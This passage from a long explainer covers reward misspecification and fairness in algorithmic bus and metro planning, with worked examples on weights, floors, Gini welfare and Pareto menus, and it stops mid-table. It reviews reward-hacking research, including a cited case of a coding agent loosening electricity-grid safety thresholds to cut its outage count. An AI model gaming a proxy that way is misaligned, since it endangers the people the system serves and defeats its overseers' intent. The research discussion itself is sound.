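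Updating also requires that the optimiser change things slowly enough for people to respond, and that it not interfere with their corrections. Bus planning meets these conditions fairly easily, because a proposed network has no effect until an agency adopts it. Knowing the sensitivities is harder, because someone has to notice that the lifts now matter more than another bus on the main road, even if no formula includes the lifts.

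*Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking as occurring when optimising a plausible proxy leaves people worse off, by their true reward, than some existing policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this standard and supports the general idea of repair. It proves that, under its conditions, the best policy for a reward corrected with feedback does at least as well by the true reward as the existing policy. For a city, the existing policy would be the current bus network. This is a modest standard, but an agency could try to check whether a new plan meets it.

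### Ten buses and two districts

Leaving out a goal can also do little harm. In a city with ten buses and two districts, for example, the agency's reward is the total number of riders, with no term for dividing the buses evenly between the districts.

Suppose first that each bus attracts 120 riders in the centre and 40 on the outskirts, however many buses are already there. The planner then sends all ten buses to the centre, which serves 1,200 riders and leaves the outskirts with no service. It would do the same if each bus attracted 41 riders in the centre and 40 on the outskirts.

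Now suppose returns diminish. With *x* buses, the centre has 300√*x* riders and the outskirts have 100√*x*. The planner sends nine buses to the centre and one to the outskirts, for 900 + 100 = 1,000 riders. This split gives the most riders, because moving the outskirts' bus to the centre would lose 100 riders and gain about 49, while moving a bus from the centre to the outskirts would lose about 51 and gain about 41.

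The outskirts keep some service because the people who live there count towards the total. The reward leaves out even division as a goal, so a centre that is three times as productive gets nine times as many buses. Even if an equal split also served 1,000 people, the reward would not favour it. An equal split serves only 894, so choosing it would mean serving 106 fewer people. A minimum level of service for the outskirts or a higher weight on riders there would also change the allocation.

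Theorem 1 does not apply here because its proof requires that increasing the omitted attribute always uses resources that the counted attributes need. In the example with diminishing returns, moving from a 10–0 split to a 9–1 split makes the division more even and also raises ridership. The two goals compete only beyond that point. Omitting a goal is least harmful when maximizing the counted goal also requires some of the omitted one.

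The protection is fragile because buses can only be assigned in whole numbers. If the outskirts had only 45√*x* riders, the first bus there would attract 45 people, fewer than the 49 gained from a tenth bus in the centre, so all ten would go to the centre again. If buses could be divided, the outskirts would still get a fraction of one.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, of which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four.

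*Regressional* failure happens whenever a measure is the true goal plus some noise, because choosing the plan with the highest measure also selects for favourable noise. If the goal and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, on average only half of a plan's apparent advantage is real. *Extremal* failure happens when optimisation reaches unusual states in which the relation between measure and goal no longer holds. *Causal* failure happens when someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link to the goal, as a teacher does by altering test scores. *Adversarial* failure involves other people with their own aims, such as the (possibly legendary) breeders in colonial India who raised cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

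Omission most closely matches a smaller case in Manheim and Garrabrant's paper, an "ignored additional cause", where the goal depends on several things and the measure relates to only some of them. They treat it as regressional or extremal, depending on how the ignored part behaves. If disability access varies between candidate networks independently of ridership, the failure is regressional. The omitted part acts like noise, and the winning network will be about average for disabled riders. If the highest ridership comes from merging stops and lengthening walks, the failure is extremal, and the winning network will be worse than average for them. Causal and adversarial failures fit omission less well, since a planner can ignore the outskirts without manipulating anything.

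Later work examines how much harm follows from leaving a goal out. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law *weak* when pushing a measure too far is merely useless for the goal, and *strong* when it is harmful. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, or how often very large gaps occur. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops this classification without assuming that the gap is independent of the goal. This matters for transport because the counted and omitted goals draw on one budget and are unlikely to be independent.

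### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set a stricter standard for a safe proxy in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy *unhackable* if no change that raises the proxy can lower the true reward. Such a proxy may score two plans equally when one is better, but it never scores the worse plan higher.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but raising the proxy score never lowers the total value to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner prefers the second result. As a rough rule, omissions are safe if the omitted details together matter no more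 than any single detail that remains.

Few transport goals pass that test. A room is either clean or not, but the service rate can rise by as little as a hundredth of a percentage point, and a gain that small is worth less than keeping the only bus in almost any district.

The problem is worse if the planner may choose at random between plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that an unhackable proxy must then either rank all plans exactly as the true reward does or treat them all as equal. Suppose that a proxy and the true goals agree on which plan is best and which is worst. The proxy values plan P the same as a lottery with a 30% chance of the best plan and a 70% chance of the worst. Under the true goals, P is worth the same as a lottery with a 60% chance of the best plan. A lottery with a 45% chance therefore ranks above P under the proxy but below P under the true goals, so the proxy is hackable.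 To avoid this, the proxy must agree with the true goals on every such comparison.

A city adopts one bus network rather than picking among several at random, so its set of possible plans is finite. For a finite set of plans, Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful unhackable proxy always exists, provided that the plans differ in what they do. However, the theorem does not identify the proxy, and nothing suggests that it would be the service rate. They also call their definition arguably too strict. Under that definition, one misranked pair among 10<sup>82</sup> networks makes a proxy hackable, even if no search would ever find that pair.

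### Paying for part of a job

Economists found the same problem in wage contracts. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) use the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores. This incentive may make teachers work harder, but it may also lead them to spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

The paper's strongest result concerns a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful, and careless work is worth nothing. Without a bonus, the contractor is willing to put in a certain amount of effort and divide it as the homeowner asks. If the contract offers any bonus for speed, however small, the contractor puts all the effort into speed. The best contract of this kind therefore pays a fixed wage, even if the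 contractor does not mind financial risk.

A city that pays a private company to run its buses faces this choice, and paying per passenger could lead the company to neglect quiet routes. A planning program has no equivalent of the fixed wage, though. A contractor on a fixed wage still has habits and some willingness to do the job well, while a program that gets the same reward for every network has no basis for choosing between them.

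Other parts of the analysis transfer better. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that rewarding a measurable task does less damage, and may even help, when effort on it makes the unmeasured task easier. Something similar happens in the two districts, where the first bus on the outskirts serves both goals. Holmstrom and Milgrom also treat constraints as substitutes for incentives, so an employer who cannot reward a task can restrict whatever competes with it. They recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. An agency could have a program design the busy routes and human planners design the coverage routes with a separate budget.

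### Wrong weights and powerful search

Adding the missing terms may not be enough, because a proxy might include everything people care about and still be too simple. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximising a proxy does harm, and argues that the problem extends to applied decision theory. It criticises the Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model partly for covering only proxies that leave attributes out.

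In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) analyse proxies that rise with every attribute people value but may trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. They assume that the attributes can take only a limited range of values. The plan that scores highest on such a proxy is always on the Pareto front, the set of plans in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. However, they prove that every plan on the front, however much people dislike it, scores highest on some proxy of this kind. In their example, a restaurant's software correctly tracks both meals served and customer satisfaction but can still sacrifice satisfaction completely. Similarly, a transport planner whose reward includes equity with a tiny weight could leave the outskirts without a bus.

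The same paper has a result for finite sets of plans. At a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings, a proxy matches human judgement on three settings but gives the fourth, a collision, the highest score. Despite the 75% agreement, an optimiser selects the collision because it looks for the highest score. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

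*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a subtler error, in which a proxy gives even a small reward for a step towards the goal and the best policy may then be to stay at that step forever. AlphaTransit counts people who board a bus, which rewards a step towards arriving. Both papers are about goals that are included but badly measured, so they show what can still go wrong after an agency adds a missing goal.

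The most pessimistic recent result concerns very capable optimisers. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) derive a lower bound on the information a designer must supply to make a fixed objective safe. The bound is the product of two quantities. The first grows with the information needed to pick out a single safe outcome. The second is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer must list, because any particular one will probably be unattainable. For a complex environment, the product can be impossibly large.

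The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another, or, in an extended version, that outcomes fall into groups with this property. This assumption fits bus networks poorly, because moving one stop by a street usually changes little, so an agency that has judged a few hundred networks knows a good deal about similar ones. The paper also defines catastrophe as doing much worse than an agent that knows nothing. Its example is a coding agent that loosens the safety thresholds on an electricity grid to reduce the count of outages, and a program that draws bus routes can't do anything comparable.

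The paper's other main theorem, Goldilocks' Law, is more useful here. It states that an optimiser with the right penalty for moving away from a baseline can beat that baseline, even if its proxy contains very little information. The table of four attributes shows the same pattern, with the best result partway along. For a bus network, the equivalent would be a limit on how many existing stops a new plan may change. The theorem does not give the right limit, which would depend on the goals that the agency could not write down.

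### How well the assumptions fit a city

A conference reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's NeurIPS paper considered its assumptions quite strong, but some of them suit transport well. Budgets are usually fixed for the year, so an extra hour of driving in one district means an hour less in another. Adding buses to one road also brings diminishing returns.

The unlimited loss in Theorem 2 does not carry over to bus planning. A city has a finite number of possible networks, and service in a district cannot fall below zero, so the loss has a limit. But an estate could still be left with no bus.

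The law may also set the minimum. If it requires an hourly bus in every district, Theorem 1 suggests that a district whose service adds nothing to the score will get exactly one bus an hour. The legal safeguard then becomes the actual level of service, and the harm depends on whether an hourly bus is good enough.

The assumption that improving each attribute takes separate resources fits some goals much better than others. Lift maintenance, spare minutes in the timetable and late-night buses on quiet routes all use money that could carry more people elsewhere, so they are the most likely to be neglected under a reward based on ridership. Access to jobs along busy roads is much less at risk, because the frequent buses that raise ridership also improve it.

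Real planners also don't optimise as completely as the theorems describe, and a weaker search may leave service in place only because it didn't find a cut that would raise the reward. This may partly explain why AlphaTransit reached fewer places than the weaker version without search, although the city's existing routes reached even fewer. If so, better algorithms will make omissions matter more, even when the reward stays the same.

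Finally, the theorems about harm describe where optimisation ends, but a real network may start far from that point, with duplicated routes and half-empty buses. A planner that counts only riders can increase ridership by reallocating this wasted capacity before it has to take service away from anyone.

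## Ways to write the missing goals into the optimiser

An agency that notices a goal missing from its reward can give that goal a weight, set a minimum that every plan must meet, or change how the reward combines the results for different groups. It can also rank its goals by priority, or have the planner produce several plans and let people choose. The city with ten buses and two districts shows that two methods can produce the same network under one pattern of demand and very different networks under another.

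### Weighted sums

The simplest method is to multiply a plan's score on each goal by a weight and add the results. If a plan scores *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v*<sub>k</sub> on *k* goals, its reward is *w*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>k</sub>*v*<sub>k</sub>. AlphaTransit's seven-term reward has this form. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls such sums by far the most popular way to combine objectives when a program makes a series of decisions.

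With diminishing returns (300√*x* riders in the centre and 100√*x* on the outskirts), a planner that counts all riders equally chooses a 9–1 split, which serves 1,000 people. Suppose the agency wants three buses on the outskirts. It can count each rider there as *w* riders, and any *w* between about 1.73 and 2.19 produces a 7–3 split. A weight of 2 works, and means the agency would give up as many as two riders in the centre to gain one on the outskirts. The new network serves 794 people in the centre and 173 on the outskirts, for a total of 967, which is 3.3% lower than before.

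This fails if returns are constant, with 120 riders per bus in the centre and 40 on the outskirts. An outskirts bus then adds 40*w* points and a centre bus adds 120. The planner sends all ten buses to the centre if *w* is below 3 and to the outskirts if it is above 3. At exactly 3, every split scores 1,200, so the reward does not favour 7–3 over any other split.

Weights can also miss a good compromise when a city has only a few options. Suppose a city can build one of three tram lines. A northern route would serve 1,000 people in the north and nobody in the south, a southern route would do the reverse, and a central route would serve 400 people on each side. With weights of one half, each outer route scores 500 and the central route scores 400. Shifting the weights raises the score of one outer route and leaves the central route at 400, so the central route can't win, although it is the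 only one that serves both halves of the city. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives the general result that where the Pareto front bends inwards, no linear weighting gives the highest score to the plans on it.

### Floors

A floor sets a minimum level of service for an area or group. Reinforcement learning handles floors with a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and one reward measures success. The constrained version has several rewards. As Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write it, the program looks for the policy π that solves

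maximise *V*<sub>0</sub>(π) subject to *V*<sub>i</sub>(π) ≥ *c*<sub>i</sub> for *i* = 1, …, *m*

where *V*<sub>i</sub> is the long-run average of reward *i* and *c*<sub>i</sub> is its floor.

In the two districts, *V*<sub>0</sub> is total ridership, *V*<sub>1</sub> is the number of outskirts buses and *c*<sub>1</sub> is 3. The best plan that meets the floor is 7–3 whether returns diminish or stay constant. The floor lowers ridership by 3.3% with diminishing returns (from 1,000 to 967) and by 20% with constant returns (from 1,200 to 960).

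A weight fixes how many riders in one district the agency will give up for a rider in another, while a floor fixes the amount of service. They give the same plan only as long as demand is what the agency expected. Suppose the centre grows until *x* buses attract 400√*x* riders there. With a weight of 2, the planner now gives the centre eight buses and the outskirts two, so the outskirts lose a bus even though nothing there has changed. With a floor, the outskirts keep three buses, but total ridership falls by 5% instead of 3% compared with a plan that has no floor. An agency that has promised people a service would probably prefer the floor, and one with a tight budget might prefer the weight.

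### Turning a floor into a price

A planner that can check every plan simply discards those below the floor. A learning program usually can't, because it discovers how a policy performs only by running it. Many methods therefore turn the floor into a weight that changes during training. They maximise the Lagrangian

*L*(π, λ) = *V*<sub>0</sub>(π) + Σ λ<sub>i</sub>(*V*<sub>i</sub>(π) − *c*<sub>i</sub>)

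where each λ<sub>i</sub>, called a Lagrange multiplier, is a price on falling short of floor *i*. The program starts with low prices, finds a good policy, and measures the results. It then updates each price to

λ<sub>i</sub> ← max(0, λ<sub>i</sub> − η(*V*<sub>i</sub> − *c*<sub>i</sub>))

and repeats. The step size η controls how fast prices change. A price rises while service is below the floor and falls while service is above it.

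With diminishing returns, a floor of three buses means serving about 173 outskirts riders. The planner starts with a 9–1 split, which serves only 100, so the extra weight on each outskirts rider rises. If the agency could assign fractional buses, the extra weight would settle at about 0.96. Each outskirts rider would then count for 1.96 in total, which matches the earlier weight of about 2.

With constant returns, adjusting the multiplier never produces a useful plan. While the multiplier is below 2, the planner sends no buses to the outskirts, so the multiplier rises. Above 2, the planner sends all ten buses there, which exceeds the floor, so the multiplier falls again. Over many rounds, the outskirts have ten buses 30% of the time and none 70% of the time. The average of three meets the floor, but the city never has the 7–3 network.

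Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found this pattern in a simple patrol problem. A simulated agent had to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place. No fixed weights produced the required behaviour, and at the critical weights every policy scored the same. They solve this by continuing to update the weights after training, while the agent is working, and letting its policy depend on them. They prove that the long-run averages then meet every required minimum and that the main reward is close to the best possible. The agent switches back and forth between behaviours, which suits a patrol but is a problem for bus passengers, who need the same route from day to day.

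The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári explains in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) that even with the correct penalty weight, many policies tie for the best score, and most of them fall below the required minimum. He compares this with rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy does equally well on average against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play is safe if the opponent adapts. In his small simulation, the policy converged when it changed slowly and the weight changed quickly. When he reversed the speeds, as he says nearly all learning papers with two speeds did, the policy kept swinging between extremes.

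### Impossible floors and misleading averages

A council might promise at least six buses to the centre and five to the outskirts when the city has only ten. The proof by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assumes that some policy exceeds every minimum by a margin, but here no policy can even meet both. At least one district is always short, so the weights on the minimums keep rising until total ridership has almost no influence on the plan.

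The error is easy to spot with two districts, but a real network might have hundreds of overlapping floors. Szepesvári shows that checking whether any deterministic policy can meet a set of floors is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A deterministic policy makes no random choices, which is the relevant case for a city that will adopt one network. If a search finds no acceptable plan, the agency may not know whether the floors are impossible to meet or the search was too weak.

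A plan can also meet a floor while serving some people badly, because the floor usually applies to an average. A 10-minute average wait may combine many short waits with a few hour-long ones. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) covers stricter constraints, including a limit on the average of the worst outcomes (conditional value at risk) and a limit that every run must stay within. The method keeps a running total of each limited quantity in the state and penalises any run that goes over. An infinite penalty rules out every policy that ever breaks the limit, so the problem has no solution if all policies sometimes do.

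*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also tracks the constraint in the state, but it replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded adjustment to the reward. This makes it possible to bound how far the program breaks the constraint during learning. The guarantee again applies to long-run averages.

None of these methods helps when service is averaged across people, because all three outskirts buses might run to one shopping street and leave an estate further out with none. The agency could set a separate minimum level of service for each estate, but the more minimums it sets, the harder it is to meet them all.

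### Welfare functions

A welfare function combines several groups' results into one score that also reflects how evenly those results are divided. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, ask for three properties. Efficiency means that a fair plan is on the Pareto front. Impartiality means that swapping two groups' results does not change the score. Equity means that moving some benefit from a better-off group to a worse-off one raises the score, as long as the transfer is smaller than the gap between them.

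The *generalised Gini index* has all three properties. It sorts the groups from worst off to best off and computes

*G*(*v*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>(1)</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>(2)</sub> + … + *w*<sub>D</sub>*v*<sub>(D)</sub>

where *v*<sub>(1)</sub> is the lowest result and the weights are positive, decrease and add up to 1. The largest weight follows whichever group is worst off, whereas an ordinary weighted sum gives it to a named group. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the 9–1 split scores 367 and the 7–3 split scores 380, so the planner chooses 7–3.

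The direction of the sort is easy to get wrong. In *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Transport Network Design through Reinforcement Learning*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2023) write that the best-off group gets the lowest weight, but their formula sorts the groups in descending order, which would give that group the highest weight. The formula in their later paper on metro lines, *Smart Transportation Without Neurons* (2026), has the same problem. These are probably misprints, but a program that followed the formulas literally would favour the people who already have the best service.

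If nearly all the Gini weight is on the worst-off group, the index becomes *maximin*, which maximises the lowest result. Researchers often call this "Rawlsian", after the philosopher John Rawls. The *Nash product* multiplies the groups' results together. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a family of functions that add up *v*<sup>1−α</sup>/(1 − α) over the groups, where *v* is a group's result, or log *v* when α = 1. Setting α to 0 gives total ridership, α = 1 gives the same ranking as the Nash product, and very large values approach maximin.

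The table applies each rule to the number of riders in the two districts. Each entry gives the split between the centre and the outskirts, then total ridership.

| Rule | Diminishing returns | Constant returns |
|---|---|---|
| Total riders | 9–1 (1,000) | 10–0 (1,200) |
| Weight of 2 on outskirts riders | 7–3 (967) | 10–0 (1,200) |
| Floor of three outskirts buses | 7–3 (967) | 7–3 (960) |
| Generalised Gini, weights 2/3 and 1/3 | 7–3 (967) | 10–0 (1,200) |
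| α = 0.5 | 7–3 (967) | 7–3 (960) |
| Nash product | 5–5 (894) | 5–5 (800) |
| Maximin | 1–9 (600) | 3–7 (640) |

With constant returns, the generalised Gini index fails for the same reason as the ordinary weight. While the outskirts are worse off, the index is a weighted sum, and a ratio of 2 between the weights is too small. Under the Nash product and the α = 0.5 rule, each extra rider counts for less as a district gains riders, so the best split can be an intermediate one.

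Maximin gives up many riders here because it sends nine buses to the outskirts, the number needed there to match the 300 riders that a single bus attracts in the centre. It also ignores gains that don't raise the minimum, so another 200 riders in the centre would not improve a plan's score, even if the outskirts lost none. The Nash product can't rank plans if a third district gets no service under any of them, because every plan then has a product of zero.

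An agency that uses a curved function doesn't have to choose a weight for each group. *FairDICE* (2025) learns a policy for a chosen α from stored data and calculates the implied weights in the process. Using stored data avoids experiments on passengers, but a city's data would contain little about districts that have never had a bus.

All of these rules are harder to apply when outcomes depend on chance. In the tram example, a coin toss between the northern and southern routes gives each side an expected 500 passengers, more than the 400 on the central route. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a fair program should apply the welfare function to expected results, which favours the coin toss. If the agency instead applies maximin to each possible outcome and then takes the average, the coin toss scores 0 and the central route 400. Expected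 results make sense for a taxi dispatcher, whose thousands of decisions a day even out, but they suit a tram line less well, because it is built only once and half the city would lose the toss.

### Levelling down

An optimiser rewarded only for equality can raise its score by making the better-off group worse off. The 2026 metro paper by Michailidis and colleagues begins with a formula for equal sharing that minimises the differences between groups. They point out that those differences are smallest when every group gets nothing, and use the generalised Gini index instead.

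Adding total service to the reward doesn't always solve this. One reward in their 2023 paper is Σ*U*<sub>a</sub> − λ var(*U*), where *U*<sub>a</sub> is the share of group *a*'s demand that the new line serves and λ sets the penalty for unequal shares. Suppose one plan serves 60% of one group's demand and 20% of another's, while a second plan serves 20% of both. The first has a total of 0.8 and a variance of 0.04, and the second has a total of 0.4 and no variance. If λ is above 10, the second plan scores higher, although it serves one group less and the other no more. The generalised Gini index never ranks such a plan higher, because all its weights are positive.

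### Choices that no formula makes

Every method so far needs someone to decide what to measure, whose results to compare and what counts as a fair division. In their review of transport research, Michailidis and colleagues identify these as the main decisions behind any fairness reward.

Changing only the measure can change the plan substantially. Suppose 1,200 people in the centre and 400 on the outskirts want to travel, and returns diminish so that *x* buses serve √*x*/4 of the demand in either district. Maximin on the number of riders gives the outskirts nine of the ten buses, while maximin on the share of demand served gives them five. The Nash product gives each district five buses under either measure, because dividing a district's result by a constant does not change which plan has the highest product.

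The choice of groups is just as important. The metro paper groups neighbourhoods in Amsterdam and Xi'an by house prices, as a proxy for poverty, so a poor tenant in an expensive area counts as well off. Disabled people live in every neighbourhood, so no grouping by neighbourhood will protect them.

The agency must also choose between equal shares and priority for people with greater need. An impartial function such as the generalised Gini index weights districts by how badly they are served, regardless of wealth, so a rich district with slightly worse buses than a poor one gets the larger weight. Named weights or floors can give priority to the poor, but someone has to name the group. The metro paper's "Rawlsian" reward counts only the demand served in the group with the lowest house prices, whatever happens to the others. In the two districts, a reward that counted only outskirts riders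 would give them all ten buses, while true maximin leaves one in the centre. Ignoring the other groups does less damage in the metro paper, because the program adds one line to an existing network and those groups keep the lines they have.

Once a fairness measure is part of the reward, it can fail like any other proxy. A planner rewarded for serving neighbourhoods with cheap housing might score highest by connecting student flats near the centre and leaving out a poor estate at the edge. A fairness measure based on recorded trips can also miss latent demand. If the plan serves 40 of an estate's 50 recorded trips, the estate's service rate is 80%, even if another 300 residents would travel if they had a decent bus. The planner would rank the estate among the best-served places in the city. An agency can look for such errors by judging the finished plan on measures that were not in the reward.

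### Strict priorities

With lexicographic ordering, the planner compares plans on the most important goal first and considers the next goal only to break a tie. This avoids setting exchange rates between goals, which seems right for goals such as safety that an agency would never knowingly trade away.

Exact ties are rare, however, so lower-ranked goals seldom affect the plan. If outskirts ridership comes first, the planner sends all ten buses there. The tenth bus adds 16 riders on the outskirts, but the centre loses its last 300. If total ridership comes first, the planner returns to the 9–1 split, and the outskirts get no extra buses.

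A threshold makes the ordering more useful. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines a rule that compares plans on the first goal until they reach a set level, and on the second goal after that. With a threshold of three outskirts buses, the rule chooses 7–3, just as a floor does. It also produces a plan when the floor cannot be met, though not always a good one. If breakdowns left the city with two buses, both would go to the outskirts.

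When programmers reduce a priority order to a single number, the reward can favour lower priorities over higher ones. *EvoIdeator* (2026), a system that generates scientific ideas, scores them on nine criteria, five of which are primary. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number it meets out of all nine. As printed, the formula therefore gives 5 to an idea that meets all five primary criteria and 7 to one that meets only three of them but all four secondary criteria.

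### A menu of plans

With the methods above, people state their priorities before they see any plans. In multi-policy learning, the planner first looks for the whole Pareto front, and people then choose from it. Vamplew and colleagues add that such a system can adapt quickly when priorities change, for example after an election, because it has already learned about the alternatives.

But the list of plans can become too long to use. In the two districts, all 11 ways to divide the buses are on the Pareto front, since moving a bus always helps one district and hurts the other. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* that the number of plans on the front can grow exponentially with the number of goals. They propose keeping only the fairer ones.

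Their test adds up the groups' results, starting with the worst-off group. For results of (8, 0), the running totals are 0 and 8. Moving 3 units to the worse-off group gives (5, 3), with running totals of 3 and 8. A plan *Lorenz-dominates* another if none of its running totals is lower and at least one is higher, so (5, 3) dominates (8, 0). A setting from 0 to 1 lets people choose how strictly to apply the test. At 0, the program removes every plan that another plan Lorenz-dominates. At 1, it only sorts each plan's results before comparing them, which removes fewer plans.

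To find the remaining plans, the researchers train one neural network. It takes the current state and a desired result for each group as inputs, and learns which actions have led to such results. The user can then ask for a different balance between groups without retraining the network.

Lorenz dominance offers limited protection against unequal plans. With diminishing returns, it removes only 10–0 and 0–10 from the 11 splits. With constant returns, it removes three splits that favour the outskirts and keeps 10–0. The last running total is always total ridership, so no plan can dominate the one that serves the most people, however unequal it is. A city that wants every district to have buses still needs a floor.

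In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) combine a menu with the generalised Gini index. Their program learns a fair policy for each of many sets of weights. They prove that, for functions like this index, the fair policies lie in the convex coverage set, which contains the plans that some ordinary weighted sum would choose, and this makes the search much easier. The result doesn't apply to a choice between a few fixed plans. In the tram example, Gini weights of 0.9 and 0.1 select the central route, which no ordinary weighted sum would select.

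### Whether one number can be enough

These difficulties are part of a wider dispute about reinforcement learning. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They meant a single-number reward, which they argued can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues replied that weighted combinations miss some of the best compromises and that a single number can't represent a lexicographic order. They also rejected the idea that one reward is the general case and several rewards a special case, pointing out that a method for any number of rewards also works for one.

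Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that maximising the expected sum of one reward can express a set of preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. One of these, independence, requires that mixing plans A and B with the same chance of plan C does not reverse a preference between A and B.

A floor on an average can break this axiom. With constant returns and a floor of three outskirts buses on average, 7–3 is better than 10–0, which misses the floor. If each plan is replaced with a coin toss between it and 0–10, both tosses meet the floor on average. The toss with 10–0 has 800 expected riders and the toss with 7–3 has 680, so the preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure. Someone could reply that the goal is at fault, since few cities would accept a coin toss between two networks that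 each leave a district without buses.

Skalse and Abate prove a stricter result for goals that combine several rewards. A single reward based only on the current state and action can rank all policies correctly only if the goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of those rewards. Except in trivial cases, such a reward can't capture maximin, lexicographic or threshold goals. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) repeats a related argument that a constrained goal may require a random policy, while a single reward always has a best policy that isn't random. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of stating a goal by what each can express.

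A fair dispatcher needs a state that records which neighbourhoods it has already served today, so a reward based only on where the cars are now is not enough. Siddique, Li and Cao therefore add each group's accumulated reward to the state. The prices in the patrol problem serve a similar purpose, because they record how far behind each region is.

The problem is less serious for a planner that draws a whole network. AlphaTransit's main reward depends on the finished network, so it could include a minimum, a product or a penalty for falling below a floor. With constant returns, the agency could subtract 1,000 points from any network with fewer than three outskirts buses. The 7–3 split would then score highest, with 960 points, although no weight can select it.

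The reward must also rank the worse plans sensibly because, as Skalse and Abate stress, real searches often don't find the best plan. With the flat penalty, 10–0 scores 200 and 8–2 only 40, so a search that starts at 10–0 and moves one bus at a time would never approach the floor. Subtracting 100 points for each bus below the floor works better, because the scores then rise from 900 at 10–0 to 920, 940 and 960 at 7–3, and fall to 880 at 6–4.

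## Simulation experiments on neighbourhoods and access

The effect of a fairness term depends on where people live, where they travel and how many vehicles the planner has. Researchers study this effect by running the same planner on the same simulated city several times, changing only the reward. In most of these experiments, the most efficient plan served some neighbourhoods or groups worse than others. Correcting this disparity raised total travel time by 9% in one study and did not reduce efficiency in another.

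### New metro lines in Xi'an and Amsterdam

Michailidis and colleagues first tested fair rewards for new metro lines in 2023, in Xi'an and Amsterdam. Their 2026 paper repeats the experiment with more search methods. Both papers divide each city into square cells. The 2026 paper uses a grid of 29 by 29 cells of one square kilometre each for Xi'an, and a grid of 35 by 47 cells half that size for Amsterdam. A program draws a line by choosing cells one at a time as stations, up to 47 in Xi'an and 21 in Amsterdam. The reward depends on the trips the line makes possible, including trips that continue on existing metro lines.

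The Xi'an demand matrix comes from a month of location data from 25 million mobile phones. Amsterdam has no such data, so Michailidis and colleagues estimated its trips with a formula in which travel rises with population density and falls with the square of distance. Two Amsterdam neighbourhoods with similar density and location therefore get similar demand, even if one is rich and the other poor.

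The 2026 paper divides the cells into five groups by house price and compares four rewards. One counts all the demand the line serves, and another counts only demand from the poorest group. The other two are generalised Gini rewards, in which the weight falls from each group to the next, by half in one and by three quarters in the other. The team ran every combination with ten random seeds so that the result would not depend on one lucky search.

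When the reward was total demand, the groups with the highest house prices gained more than those with the lowest in both cities, although house prices are not part of that reward. The gap was wider in Amsterdam, where expensive areas dominate the centre, than in Xi'an, where the groups live closer together. Both Gini rewards made the results more equal, but steeper weights led to a larger loss of total demand.

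With the reward for the poorest group, the line in Xi'an also helped other groups. The line in Amsterdam mainly helped residents of the southeast, where the city's cheapest areas cluster.

A calculation shows why segregation would matter. Suppose a line can serve ten cells. In a fully mixed city, every cell has 100 trips, 20 from each group, so a line designed for the poorest group serves as many trips as any other. In a fully segregated city, ten central cells have 150 trips each, none of them from the poorest group, and ten cells at the edge have 100 each, all from that group. A line for the poorest group then serves 1,000 trips, while a line through the centre serves 1,500, so giving the poorest group priority reduces the number of trips served by a third.

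Two cities are too few to prove that segregation explains the difference. Xi'an and Amsterdam also differ in their demand data, the length of the new line and their existing metro networks. A cleaner test would keep Amsterdam's map but shuffle the house prices among its cells.

### Why the metro scores do not give a price

The 2026 paper reports these average scores for deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network, and for a genetic algorithm.

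| Reward | Xi'an, deep learning | Xi'an, genetic algorithm | Amsterdam, deep learning | Amsterdam, genetic algorithm |
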